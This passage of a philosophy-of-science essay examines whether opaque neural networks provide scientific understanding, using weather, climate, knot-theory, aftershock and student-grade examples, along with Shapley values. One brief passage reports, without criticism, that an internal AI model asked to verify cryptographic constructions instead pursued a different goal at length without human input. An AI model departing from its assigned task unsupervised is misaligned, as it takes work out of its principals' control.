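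The scientist can accept premises (i) and (d), and also that (d) hides a correct explanation. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing it oneself. The scientist similarly has a reasonable belief about the network but no explanation of the storm.

She may have some justification for this belief. The temperature and pressure in the morning are causally relevant to the weather in the afternoon, so the network at least has access to the right quantities. She must also show that it uses them, for example by disabling some of its units and measuring the effect on the forecast. She might then argue that the network could hardly forecast so well if its explanatory assumptions were false. But the network might contain only a possible explanation, or succeed by following correlations. Beisbart allowed that success over an extremely broad range of phenomena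 would make this less likely. He considered the networks of his time too narrow for that argument but left open whether it might work later.

This leaves the scientist's abilities. Beisbart draws on an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, who requires people to be able to follow an explanation, give it in their own words and apply it to similar cases. Someone who understands why the storm broke out could say what would have happened if the air had been drier. The scientist could try to meet this requirement in two ways:

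- She could run the network so often that she learns to anticipate its forecasts, including what drier air would do.
- She could change the humidity in the input and let the network work out the consequence.

Beisbart thinks neither is enough, because neither gives her an explanation from which to draw the conclusion. If she has learned to anticipate the forecasts, she has some objectual understanding of storms, a grasp of how their features are related. If she relies on the network, then strictly speaking, only the scientist and computer together can draw the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Teller had used a similar idea to defend computer proofs, arguing that a mathematician can survey a long proof with a computer's help. Beisbart replies that people who ask whether networks give understanding want to know what humans understand without such help.

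That reply is too strict as stated. Meteorologists also need computers to get detailed results from the equations of fluid motion, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the weather. The important difference is that a meteorologist knows the equations and can use them to reason roughly about what drier air would do. Even if somebody extracted an explanation from a weather network, it might have too many parameters for anyone to reason with. Justin reports a related argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that a more complex explanation is still an explanation but is harder to understand.

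Beisbart also considers whether his example is unfair to networks. A person who runs somebody else's weather simulation may know nothing about it and be equally unable to explain a storm. But the explanation was available to whoever built the simulation. With a network like Weyn's, perhaps nobody has ever known the explanation, including the people who trained it.

### Do networks explain in their own way?

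A defender of networks could reject Beisbart's list of what makes an argument explanatory. Many philosophers think there are several kinds of explanation, and a new technology might add another. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, who simulate artificial societies, suggested in 1996 that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?" By that standard, reproducing the storm with a network counts as explaining it.

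Beisbart answers that philosophers should not introduce new kinds of explanation without need. He adds that if everything that reproduces a phenomenon explains it, explaining is no different from describing. The second answer is better, because a program that stored every weather observation of the past 40 years could perfectly reproduce any storm in the archive without explaining it.

Another defence is that networks explain because they are models, as scientific models often do. Beisbart asks what a network is a model of. Its units make it a very simple model of brain tissue, and its training may make it a model of human learning, but neither has anything to do with storms. It also models patterns in data, but fitting a bell curve to people's heights does not explain why they are distributed that way. Models that explain do so because they contain laws, causes or mechanisms, or because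 they come with a story people can follow.

Sullivan now argues, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, that machine learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models. Toy models can be useful even if they bear little resemblance to their targets, so the comparison helps to explain how a trained network could be too. But anyone can state the assumptions of a toy model such as Schelling's and check them against the world, whereas a scientist first has to discover the assumptions of a trained network. The comparison therefore does not remove the need to understand something about the network.

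### Cases from climate science and cosmology

The optimists also have examples from scientific practice. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger (2020) discuss a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict the Earth's monthly surface temperature. Its inputs describe forcing, roughly the factors that change how much energy enters or leaves the atmosphere. Researchers ran the model once with the forcing caused by human activity and once without it. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human part:

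estimated human effect = f(natural + human forcing) − f(natural forcing only)

This applies John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. If the model represents the climate accurately, the result is evidence that humans caused at least part of the warming.

Beisbart accepts this and agrees that the model increased understanding in one sense. The researchers did not need to know the model's internal workings either, which supports Sullivan's view. But they compared several runs instead of obtaining just one prediction, and they relied on two assumptions that they could not get from the model.

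One assumption is that the model correctly tracks how temperature depends on forcing. The other is that the input is not a proxy for another cause that the model leaves out. The second assumption would fail for a model that learned to predict storms from barometer readings. Lowering the reading in its input would make it predict a storm, but turning a barometer's needle can't cause one, because the reading and the storm both depend on air pressure. Climate scientists can rule out such errors only because they already know a great deal about the climate. The forest also identifies one cause without describing how greenhouse gases warm the Earth, which scientists knew from physics.

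Helen Meskhidze discusses a case from cosmology that depends on earlier knowledge in another way. Researchers trained a network to imitate slow simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. The network, called an emulator, is fast enough that they can run it many times to find which values of the basic cosmological quantities would produce the distribution that astronomers observe. They have good reason to trust these results because the simulations represent the underlying physics. The physics that explains the distribution therefore comes from the simulations, not from the network.

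Julie Jebeile, Vincent Lam and Tim Räz (2020) examined networks that replace the calculation of convection in a climate model. They judged the networks by several criteria, including accuracy, consistency with known physics and how easily people can grasp them, and found that the networks differ from older statistical tools only in degree. This finding concerns what a network contributes to a larger physics-based model, but they were sceptical that the networks themselves represent the processes behind their outputs.

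Wolfgang Pietsch makes the most general case for optimism, arguing that machine learning is a form of induction that compares many cases and eliminates factors that make no difference to the outcome. A network that predicts well under many conditions would then have learned which factors are causally relevant. The argument is plausible if the data include all the relevant causes, but they often do not. The pneumonia records, for example, contained no information about treatment.

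### What both sides can accept

Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can contribute to objectual understanding by establishing correlations, and that it can suggest ideas for further research. A doctor who learned from Deep Patient that certain diseases tend to follow certain entries in a medical record would know more about how these things are connected, even if she could not follow any of the network's calculations. Sullivan's claim that opacity does no harm is most convincing for this kind of understanding.

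Explanatory understanding also requires the doctor to know more about the model. To use Deep Patient to explain why a particular patient fell ill, she would have to know at least which parts of the record led to the prediction, and have evidence that they correspond to causes of the disease. Sullivan can accept this too, since she excludes black boxes about which we know only the inputs and outputs, and grants that feature importance can matter. How much the doctor needs to know depends on her question and on how much is already known about the disease, but she does not need to know every weight.

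## Can a model lead to an explanation that stands without it?

Deep Patient might draw a doctor's attention to an unexpected link between two diseases, even if she never used it to explain anyone's illness. She could then study the link in the laboratory and in new patients. If she found the reason for it, her explanation would be about cells and organs, and another doctor could check it without knowing about Deep Patient.

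### Finding an idea and defending it

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists often use opaque networks in this way, and that philosophers who worry about opacity have paid too little attention to this use. He relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how people arrive at a claim, and the context of justification, which covers how they show that it is true. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The daydream is not evidence for or against the structure, which chemists accept because of later evidence.

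Duede thinks opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, as they do with the predicted shape of a protein. If their reason for believing the output lies in the network's internal logic, and nobody can follow that logic, nobody can properly evaluate the reason. He thinks accuracy on test data falls short of what most disciplines require. (Durán and Formanek, by contrast, think reliability can justify belief in results nobody can trace.) But scientists can instead use the output to choose a hypothesis, which they then justify "by means distinct from those used to produce it". Accuracy on test data is enough for this purpose, because a misleading output wastes time but doesn't make a false hypothesis pass a later test.

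In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan draw a related distinction between a model explanation, in which the model's content itself explains the phenomenon, and a model-induced explanation, which people reach by working with a model. One of their examples comes from the philosopher Alisa Bokulich. In some species of sparrow, the feathers vary from pale to dark. A model from game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, shows that birds can successfully use colour to signal their status, which avoids fights over food and other resources. Bokulich calls this a model explanation. Lawler and Sullivan call it model-induced, because the explanation is about feathers, status and fights, and the model is not part of it. They examine three standard examples of model explanation and conclude that all three are model-induced.

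Beisbart's reconstruction of a weather forecast includes the learned function as a premise, so any explanation it gave would depend on the model. His doubts about the reconstruction therefore leave open whether a weather network could prompt a meteorologist to find an explanation in terms of air and water.

The sparrow example also shows that an explanation can leave out a model and still depend on it for support. Biologists believe that the colour signal is a stable strategy partly because of a demonstration in the game theory model. They can rely on the model in this way because anyone can check the demonstration. If the same idea had come from an opaque network, they would need a new reason to believe it. An explanation stands without the model only if it meets both Lawler and Sullivan's condition on content and Duede's condition on justification.

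Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that scientists can use interpretability methods at this early stage to find out what a model is really a model of, to investigate causes in complicated systems, and to generate hypotheses. The COVID-19 networks illustrate the first use. When researchers discovered that the networks responded to text markers, they learned that the networks were partly models of where an X-ray came from. On causes, the 2020 paper says scientists can use the methods to "engage in causal inference". The later version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says more carefully that they can identify starting points for future work on relationships that may be causal. The asthma rule is a good reason to prefer the more careful claim.

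### Three routes from a model to a phenomenon

Boge holds that scientists ultimately explain models in order to understand phenomena, and describes three ways they might reach that understanding. These ways require very different amounts of knowledge about the model.

Scientists can learn the model's method and use it themselves. This requires the most understanding of the model, because they have to know, at least in outline, how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. As a simple example, someone who learns the Pizza method from a small network that adds numbers on a clock has a new way to do that addition. Boge says that scientists can learn something about the phenomenon even from a reliability check, if it reveals that the model relies on a feature nobody had thought relevant.

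Researchers can also build a second model that matches the network's predictions and, unlike the network, explains them. To do this, they mainly need to know which quantities the network relies on, and they can ignore how its units combine them. Boge cites physicists who searched among quantities they already understood for ones that would reproduce a network's decisions, and others who turned what a network had learned into a readable formula. He thinks this route can provide a fair amount of understanding. But he notes that researchers have tried these techniques on well-understood benchmark data, and that new and poorly understood data may be much harder.

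The last route is to learn directly from the network's outputs without explaining the network. Boge expects this to give only a weaker, objectual understanding of how things are related. He still considers it valuable because it may lead to new explanations when it is part of a larger research project.

### From a network to a theorem about knots

The best-documented example of a model leading to an independent explanation comes from mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), researchers at DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney looked for unknown relationships between properties of knots.

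A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and its volume and other measurements are geometric invariants. Other invariants come from algebra, including the signature σ, a whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

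The researchers trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right for 78 per cent of knots outside its training data, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and was never off by more than 2. This was good evidence that the signature is connected to the geometric invariants, but the network did not show how.

To narrow the search, they calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each input:

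rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L measures the error in predicting a knot's signature, and xᵢ is one of the geometric inputs. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, this surface forms a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, goes once around it. Mathematicians write both sides as complex numbers and choose λ to be real, so the three inputs were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network given only these three numbers did as well as the original.

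The mathematicians then had to work out how the numbers were related to the signature. Plots of the data led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part, and K is the knot. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, so the network was no longer needed. The linear model was accurate because the slope is roughly twice the signature, a relationship that is visible on a graph. One knot with 12 crossings, for example, has a signature of −8 and a slope of about −18.6.

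They first conjectured that the difference between the two is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported this. The team had generated about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and another million random ones with 80. But the conjecture is false. The researchers disproved it by building knots of an unusual kind from braids.

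Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, show why a bound based on volume fails for the difference between a knot's slope and twice its signature. Suppose we give q full twists to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction. Apart from a bounded error, the slope becomes −9q and twice the signature becomes −8q, so the difference grows like q. The volume stays below a fixed limit however large q is, so no choice of constants in the bound can work for every knot in the series.

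The corrected theorem includes another measurement, the injectivity radius inj(K), which indicates how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its narrowest. This had been one of the next most important inputs in the sensitivity analysis. The theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

In practice, the injectivity radius is rarely very small, and Davies and colleagues suggest that c could be as low as 0.3. They also proved a version without the injectivity radius, which instead corrects the slope for certain short loops in the space around the knot.

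Their proof explains why the slope and the signature are related. They cut the space around the knot into tetrahedra small enough to fit its narrowest parts. A piece about inj(K) wide has a volume of about inj(K)³, so filling the space takes roughly vol(K)/inj(K)³ pieces. Within these pieces, they construct a surface whose edge is the knot and whose complexity is limited by the number of pieces. The winding number of the surface's edge around the knot is the even whole number closest to the natural slope. Gordon and Litherland had already proved that, for any such surface, the knot's signature is half the winding number plus a correction limited by the surface's complexity.

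A mathematician who follows this argument understands why geometry predicts the signature and can say what would change if the space had a very narrow part. She doesn't need to know anything about the network, which has no role in the proof. Davies and colleagues mention the network in a short account of their methods.

### How much did they need to know about the network?

Duede uses the knot theorem as one of his main examples of a discovery for which opacity was irrelevant. He considers the objection that the sensitivity analysis was a way of interpreting the network. He replies that the analysis concerned only the inputs, whose meaning everyone already knew, and that it merely saved time, since the researchers could have found the important inputs by training networks on different combinations of inputs.

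Duede is right about the proof, which would be equally valid if the sensitivity analysis had been wrong. His reply is less convincing about the discovery. Whether the researchers measured the network's sensitivity or tried different inputs, they had to learn something about what its predictions depended on. Saving time can also determine whether people make a discovery at all. In Creel's terms, the researchers gained a little functional transparency and no structural transparency, since nobody worked out what the 900 units in the middle were doing. This limited insight was enough because once the mathematicians knew where to look, they could do the rest themselves.

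Saliency methods have a poor record, as the tests with randomised networks and noise sensors showed, but their weaknesses did little harm here. The researchers checked the three inputs by retraining, and a misleading result would have led them to a conjecture they could not prove. Their false conjecture came from the data they happened to sample. Davies and colleagues warn that patterns found with a network hold only for the kinds of objects in its dataset, and the knots that disproved the conjecture were not typical.

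### A proof written by a model

The knot researchers got a hint from a network and found the proof themselves. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), an AI model supplied the proof as well. The paper refuted two hypotheses on which computer scientists had based many other results.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The classical methods take about n³ steps. After decades of small improvements, many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. They used this to argue that other problems were hard too, by showing that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths. Alman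 and Vassilevska Williams prove that both exponents can be lowered, from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths.

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind them. In doing so, the model produced 16 million tokens, or fragments of text, without human input. Anthropic shared the result with the two computer scientists, who simplified, strengthened and extended it. They kept the central algorithm but presented it differently, and they linked it to the famous problems using connections researchers already knew rather than the model's own.

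Both problems can be turned into multiplying two large tables of numbers when only a small share of the entries in the product is needed. One table has N rows and only D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns. Standard fast methods calculate all N² entries of the product. One such method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, splits the calculation into a tree of smaller and smaller parts, ending in simple multiplications. The new algorithm skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a needed entry.

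This saves work because the wanted entries together need far fewer than all the leaves. Each entry has only one leaf to itself and shares all its others with many entries, so N²/√D wanted entries need only about N²/D^(1/18) leaves, fewer than the number of entries in the full answer.

Someone who follows the proof understands why the faster method works and can see its limits, such as why it requires thin tables. The proof does not show what led the model to an algebraic identity that worked, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities without success. But a reader does not need to know how the model found it to understand 3SUM, just as a chemist does not need to know about Kekulé's daydream to understand benzene.

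Other gaps are mathematical. Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not know the lowest possible exponents, or whether other identities could serve the same purpose. They say it would be interesting to understand why if no other identities can. Knowing how the model works would not obviously answer these questions.

The case does not fit easily into Boge's scheme. He expects learning directly from a model's output to give only a weak form of understanding, which is reasonable for outputs such as a forecast or a diagnosis. But the output the computer scientists learned from was an argument, and people can gain explanatory understanding by studying an argument even if its source is completely opaque to them.

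### Checked but not grasped

After Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to translate their main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Suppose a programmer knows only that Lean accepted the proof. She knows on excellent grounds that 3SUM has a faster algorithm, but she lacks explanatory understanding because she cannot say why it does, or what would happen if the tables were less thin.

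She may still gain some objectual understanding. Computer scientists have shown that a faster method for shortest paths also gives faster methods for many other problems, including a standard way of comparing the structures of RNA molecules. If she knows about these connections, she can infer from the theorem, without following its proof, that a whole group of problems is easier than people thought.

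Mathematicians usually want more than this. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also favoured clarity. With Claude's help they had found algorithms with slightly better exponents, but they left out these algorithms for being much more complicated. They also explained the main algorithm without the field's specialised language so that more people could follow it.

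In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes looking for his own proof after AI helped to solve one of his open problems. The proof he found was two pages long and slightly stronger. He valued it partly because he could keep it in his head, though he admits that this is always easier with one's own proofs. He already knew that the result was true, but his proof gave him a better grasp of why.

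People can show that they understand a proof by improving on it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Some proofs will be harder to understand. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that AI has an advantage in sophisticated constructions, where a person has to keep many things in mind at once. Such a proof could be published and verified, yet still take people years to understand.

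### Why the route is slower outside mathematics

A proof contains everything a qualified reader needs to check it. Collas (2026) considers mathematics uniquely well placed among the sciences because people can verify a proof without anyone's permission. A network that predicts a storm or a disease usually provides only the prediction. Even if it also gave an explanation in words, scientists would have to check that explanation against the world.

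Duede's other example is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the ground into blocks, and the network estimated the probability of an aftershock in each one. Its AUC was 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the ground accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these measures relevant.

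This is one of Boge's routes, the search for an explanatory model that matches a network's predictions. The researchers did not need to look inside the network, so they needed to know even less about it than the knot theorem required. Duede says the network plays no part in justifying the improved theory, which fits basic physical principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

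The match between the three quantities and the network's output is evidence about the network. It gives geophysicists a good reason to investigate these quantities, but it does not show that they cause aftershocks. The knot researchers had a similar match between the slope and the signature, and they then proved a theorem. Geophysicists have to rely on physical reasoning, experiments on rock and records of other earthquakes, which can support the theory but cannot prove it as a theorem is proved.

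Mathematicians can also discover their errors more easily. The knot researchers could generate millions of examples and then construct special knots to disprove their own conjecture, whereas a geophysicist cannot create an unusual earthquake to test a hypothesis.

Another project by Davies and colleagues shows how the standards of mathematics differ from those of most sciences. With the help of a network, they found a formula for certain polynomials that describe symmetry. It gave the right answer in all of about 3 million cases, and in more than 130,000 larger ones. Most sciences would consider a rule with that record extremely well confirmed, but the team published the general formula as a conjecture because they had proved only that one version of it always works.

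Scientists outside mathematics can also arrive at explanations that stand without the model. Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, recommends using explanations of AI models to look for rules that describe a phenomenon, and then testing those rules by experiment. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that the output of interpretability methods can be useful for science when it is properly embedded in a research process. A doctor who got her idea from Deep Patient might need years of laboratory work and clinical studies before her explanation no longer depended on the network.

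## When does a fact about a model support a claim about the world?

The knot theorem and the theory of aftershocks both began with a network, but the evidence for them came from elsewhere. Scientists often treat what they find in a trained model as evidence about the world. For instance, if a model's forecasts of crop yields depend heavily on rainfall, they want to conclude that rainfall matters to crops. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) set out conditions under which such a conclusion is legitimate. They observe that researchers usually know that such results describe a model, but often imply that they hold for the world too.

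Their account covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single population.

### Models whose parts stand for something

In Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon, the variables describe the two bodies, the equation describes their attraction, and the parameters are their masses and the gravitational constant. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a model elementwise representational, meaning that every variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the phenomenon. Scientists deliberately build models this way by choosing a few variables and trying to interpret or remove any element that turns out to have no meaning. Few models meet the standard completely. Even a simple statistical model has a noise term, which covers whatever the model leaves out.

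Their main example uses records from Portuguese schools, with grades from 0 to 20 in Portuguese and mathematics and 30 other facts about each student, such as age and parents' education. An educator who wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills can begin with a straight line:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77x

Here x is a student's Portuguese grade minus the mean of 12.55. A student with an average Portuguese grade has a predicted maths grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in maths (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91).

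However, the line predicts badly. Its mean squared error on new students is 16.0, so it is typically off by about 4 points. A neural network given all the information about each student has an error of 8.9, or about 3 points. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the line uses only one input. Freiesleben and colleagues add in the version they published in 2024 that a linear model with all the inputs has an error of 12.4. About half of the improvement therefore came from the extra information, and the rest from replacing the linear model with a network.

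The educator's network is more accurate, but its individual weights no longer have a clear meaning. A weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that closer study will show that parts of networks stand for recognisable concepts, as some researchers hope. Standard training does not require units to have separate meanings, and dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, discourages it. One well-known unit in an image network responded strongly to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Changing a unit also often does not affect the prediction as its supposed concept would suggest.

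They conclude that analysing single elements is a hopeless way to learn about the world. This may be too pessimistic about combinations of elements. For example, the cyclone feature that influenced GraphCast's forecasts was a pattern across many units.

### Can the whole represent something if the parts do not?

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon, an idea they call holistic representation. In a network that predicts students' grades from their records, for example, no single weight represents the link between language and mathematics, but the complete mapping from records to predicted grades may still capture it.

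Boge emphasises what networks lack. He compares them with the equation for an oscillation that gradually dies down:

x″ + γx′ + ω²x = 0

A physicist can use an equation containing x and γ to describe a mass on a spring, with x as the mass's position and γ reflecting friction. A biologist can use the same equation for a population that fluctuates around its usual size, which gives x and γ new meanings. If someone relabels a network's inputs and outputs, its predictions are about something new, but its weights still have no meaning. Boge concludes that networks begin as instruments for prediction. Scientists may later interpret a network in a way that suggests an explanatory model, but in his view that model does not exist until they construct it.

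Sullivan, who compares networks to highly idealised toy models, argues that a network can represent its target without resembling it. She adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model represents something if a suitable key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours looks less like him than the original, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both. Similarly, the melanoma classifier receives resized pictures as arrays of numbers, and someone who knows how to reverse these changes can still relate the arrays to moles.

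Getting from a trained network to a claim about melanoma takes two steps. An interpretability method first turns the network's weights into a list of features that people can understand. Someone then has to connect these features to the disease, and the resulting claim should be weaker than the fact about the model. For example, the network definitely classified a particular mole as a melanoma, but the scientist may conclude only that certain differences in pigment can indicate melanoma. Sullivan grants that the right way to make this second step may be unknown for a particular network, and suggests that opacity might start to matter here.

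These views are largely compatible, and none of them requires individual weights to mean anything. Boge denies that networks explain, but his view allows them to capture associations in data. Sullivan leaves open where the key comes from, and Freiesleben and colleagues derive one from statistics for a limited range of claims. For the pneumonia model, the right key translates the asthma term into a claim about risk under the usual care, not about the effect of asthma.

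### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two purposes for examining a trained model. One is model audit, which means learning about the model itself, for instance whether it has faults or meets a legal standard. The other is scientific inference, which means using the model to draw conclusions about the phenomenon it models.

An auditor is sceptical of the model and has something to check it against, such as known answers or a rule about discrimination. She may care about a single weight, or about how the model handles a combination of inputs that never occurs in reality. A scientist who draws inferences from the model has to trust it to some extent, because she hopes to learn something new from it. She needs properties of the model that correspond to something in the phenomenon, so its response to inputs that never occur is no use to her.

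The same result can therefore be right for an audit and misleading for inference. For example, permutation importance can show that a model depends on a sensor that records only noise. Audits still matter to scientists, because a researcher can't justify drawing conclusions about lungs from an X-ray model without checking whether the model depends on text markers.

### From a question to an estimate

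The 2022 version of the proposal has five steps. The 2024 version combines the second and third, but the reasoning is the same.

The educator begins with the phenomenon and formalises her question. Let Y be a student's maths grade and P the Portuguese grade. She wants to know the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade:

Q = E[Y | P]

Next she has to show that the optimal predictor could answer this question. The optimal predictor, m, is the mapping with the smallest possible expected error for a given population, set of inputs and measure of error. Nobody has it, but statistical theory describes what it would return:

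| Measure of error | Output of the optimal predictor |
|---|---|
| Squared error | The average of Y among cases with the same inputs |
| Absolute error | The median of Y among those cases |
| Right or wrong | The most common value of Y among those cases |
| Cross-entropy (a penalty on the predicted probabilities) | The probability of each value of Y |

Suppose that three students with identical records have maths grades of 8, 9 and 16. The best prediction is the mean, 11, if the educator measures squared error, and the median, 9, if she measures absolute error. How people train a network therefore partly determines what it can represent. Her network minimised squared error, so it approximates the mean grade of students with the same record.

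The optimal predictor also uses the rest of each student's record, Z, which is not part of her question. She can remove it by averaging:

E[Y | P] = E[m(P, Z) | P]

Suppose that half of the students with a 14 in Portuguese study a lot and have a predicted maths grade of 15, while the other half study little and have a predicted grade of 11. The average prediction for students with a 14 is then 13. To calculate this average for every Portuguese grade, the educator needs to know how the other characteristics are distributed among students with that grade. Freiesleben and colleagues call such extra knowledge K. If she could not answer her question even with the optimal predictor and K, a trained network could not answer it either.

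In the third step, she defines a property descriptor, a function g that takes a model and returns the answer to her question. Applied to the optimal predictor, it must give exactly Q. Applied to her trained network, m̂, it gives

g(m̂)(p) = E[m̂(P, Z) | P = p]

This is the marginal plot, also called a conditional partial dependence plot, that correctly gave the noise sensor no importance. A descriptor has to be continuous, meaning that it gives nearly the same answers for models that make nearly the same predictions for real cases. Otherwise, a small imperfection in the network could lead to a completely wrong conclusion.

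In the fourth step, she estimates the answer from a limited number of students. For each Portuguese grade p, she averages the network's predictions over the n students who have that grade:

ĝ(p) = (1/n) Σ m̂(record of student i)

Few students had very low grades, so Freiesleben and colleagues added six copies of the data in which they raised or lowered every Portuguese grade by 1, 2 or 3 points. They argued that this was reasonable because students' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. The added copies let them calculate a value for a grade of 3, which no student in the original data had. But that value depends on the assumption that a student with a slightly better grade might have scored 3 with the rest of her record unchanged.

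The resulting curve rises between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17 and is fairly flat on either side. To find out how much of it to believe, the educator takes the last step and quantifies two errors:

model error = distance between g(m) and g(m̂)

estimation error = distance between g(m̂) and ĝ

The model error arises because the educator's trained network is not the optimal predictor, and the estimation error arises because she has limited data for describing the network. She cannot calculate either exactly, but she can see how much the curve varies when she resamples the students and retrains the network. Most of the uncertainty came from the model error. The 95 per cent confidence bands were narrow for Portuguese grades from about 8 to 17 and wide outside that range. The educator can therefore trust the rising part of the curve, but should not conclude from its flat ends that language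 skills stop mattering for the weakest or strongest students.

### What the confidence bands leave out

With squared distance, the expected model error has two parts:

expected model error = bias² + variance

Retraining shows the variance, but all the retrained networks might be wrong in the same direction. For instance, if training discourages large weights, every network may produce a curve that is too flat, and the bands will be narrow around the wrong answer. The combined bands are valid only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that it finds the optimal predictor on average over many training sets. In 2022, Freiesleben and colleagues called this assumption "strong and unfortunately not testable". In 2024, they pointed to statistical corrections that reduce bias and warned that tuning a model for the best overall accuracy can make it worse at answering a particular question.

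The bands also describe only what would happen if the educator drew more students from the population that supplied the data. She cannot use them to draw conclusions about students in Finland, or about the same schools after a curriculum reform, because the optimal predictor may be different in those cases.

The educator might not need a network, since she could average the actual maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. The network's lower error doesn't show that she needs it, because the error is lower partly due to information about students that her question leaves out. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown their approach to be the best. They cite early comparisons suggesting that targeted learning, which estimates the quantity of interest more directly, may be better for standard tasks such as measuring the importance of an input.

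The indirect route makes more sense when scientists have a good model but lack access to its training data or the means to build another, as with the protein model AlphaFold. It can also help when inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure, since the model can estimate outcomes between known cases. Researchers who have already trained a model for prediction can gain some further insight with little extra work. Images are a harder case, because scientists ask about tumours or hearts, and nobody knows how to state those questions in terms of individual pixels.

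### True to the model or true to the data

Interpretability methods often disagree about the same model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that two methods can meaningfully disagree only if they answer different questions, since methods that estimate the same quantity must agree once there is enough data. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that researchers have to choose between two versions of Shapley values according to what they want to know.

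The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the players. In machine learning, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Suppose we reveal the inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. The result may depend on the order, so we average over all orders:

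φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, S is the set of inputs revealed before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Observational Shapley values compute this expectation by drawing the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones, while interventional Shapley values draw them independently of the known ones, even when the inputs are related.

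Take a model that simply returns its first input, f = x₁. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case we want to explain, both equal 1. With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0, and once x₁ is known the output is 1. If only x₂ is known, the interventional version still expects an output of 0. The observational version expects 0.8, because cases with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8. The credit for (x₁, x₂) is then:

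| Order of revealing | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₂, then x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The interventional values, (1, 0), measure how the output depends on what someone enters into the program, which is what an auditor wants to know. Changing x₂ makes no difference to the output, so x₂ gets no credit. The observational values, (0.6, 0.4), measure how much information each input gives about the output in cases like those in the data. Learning that x₂ is 1 helps predict the output, even though the program never uses x₂.

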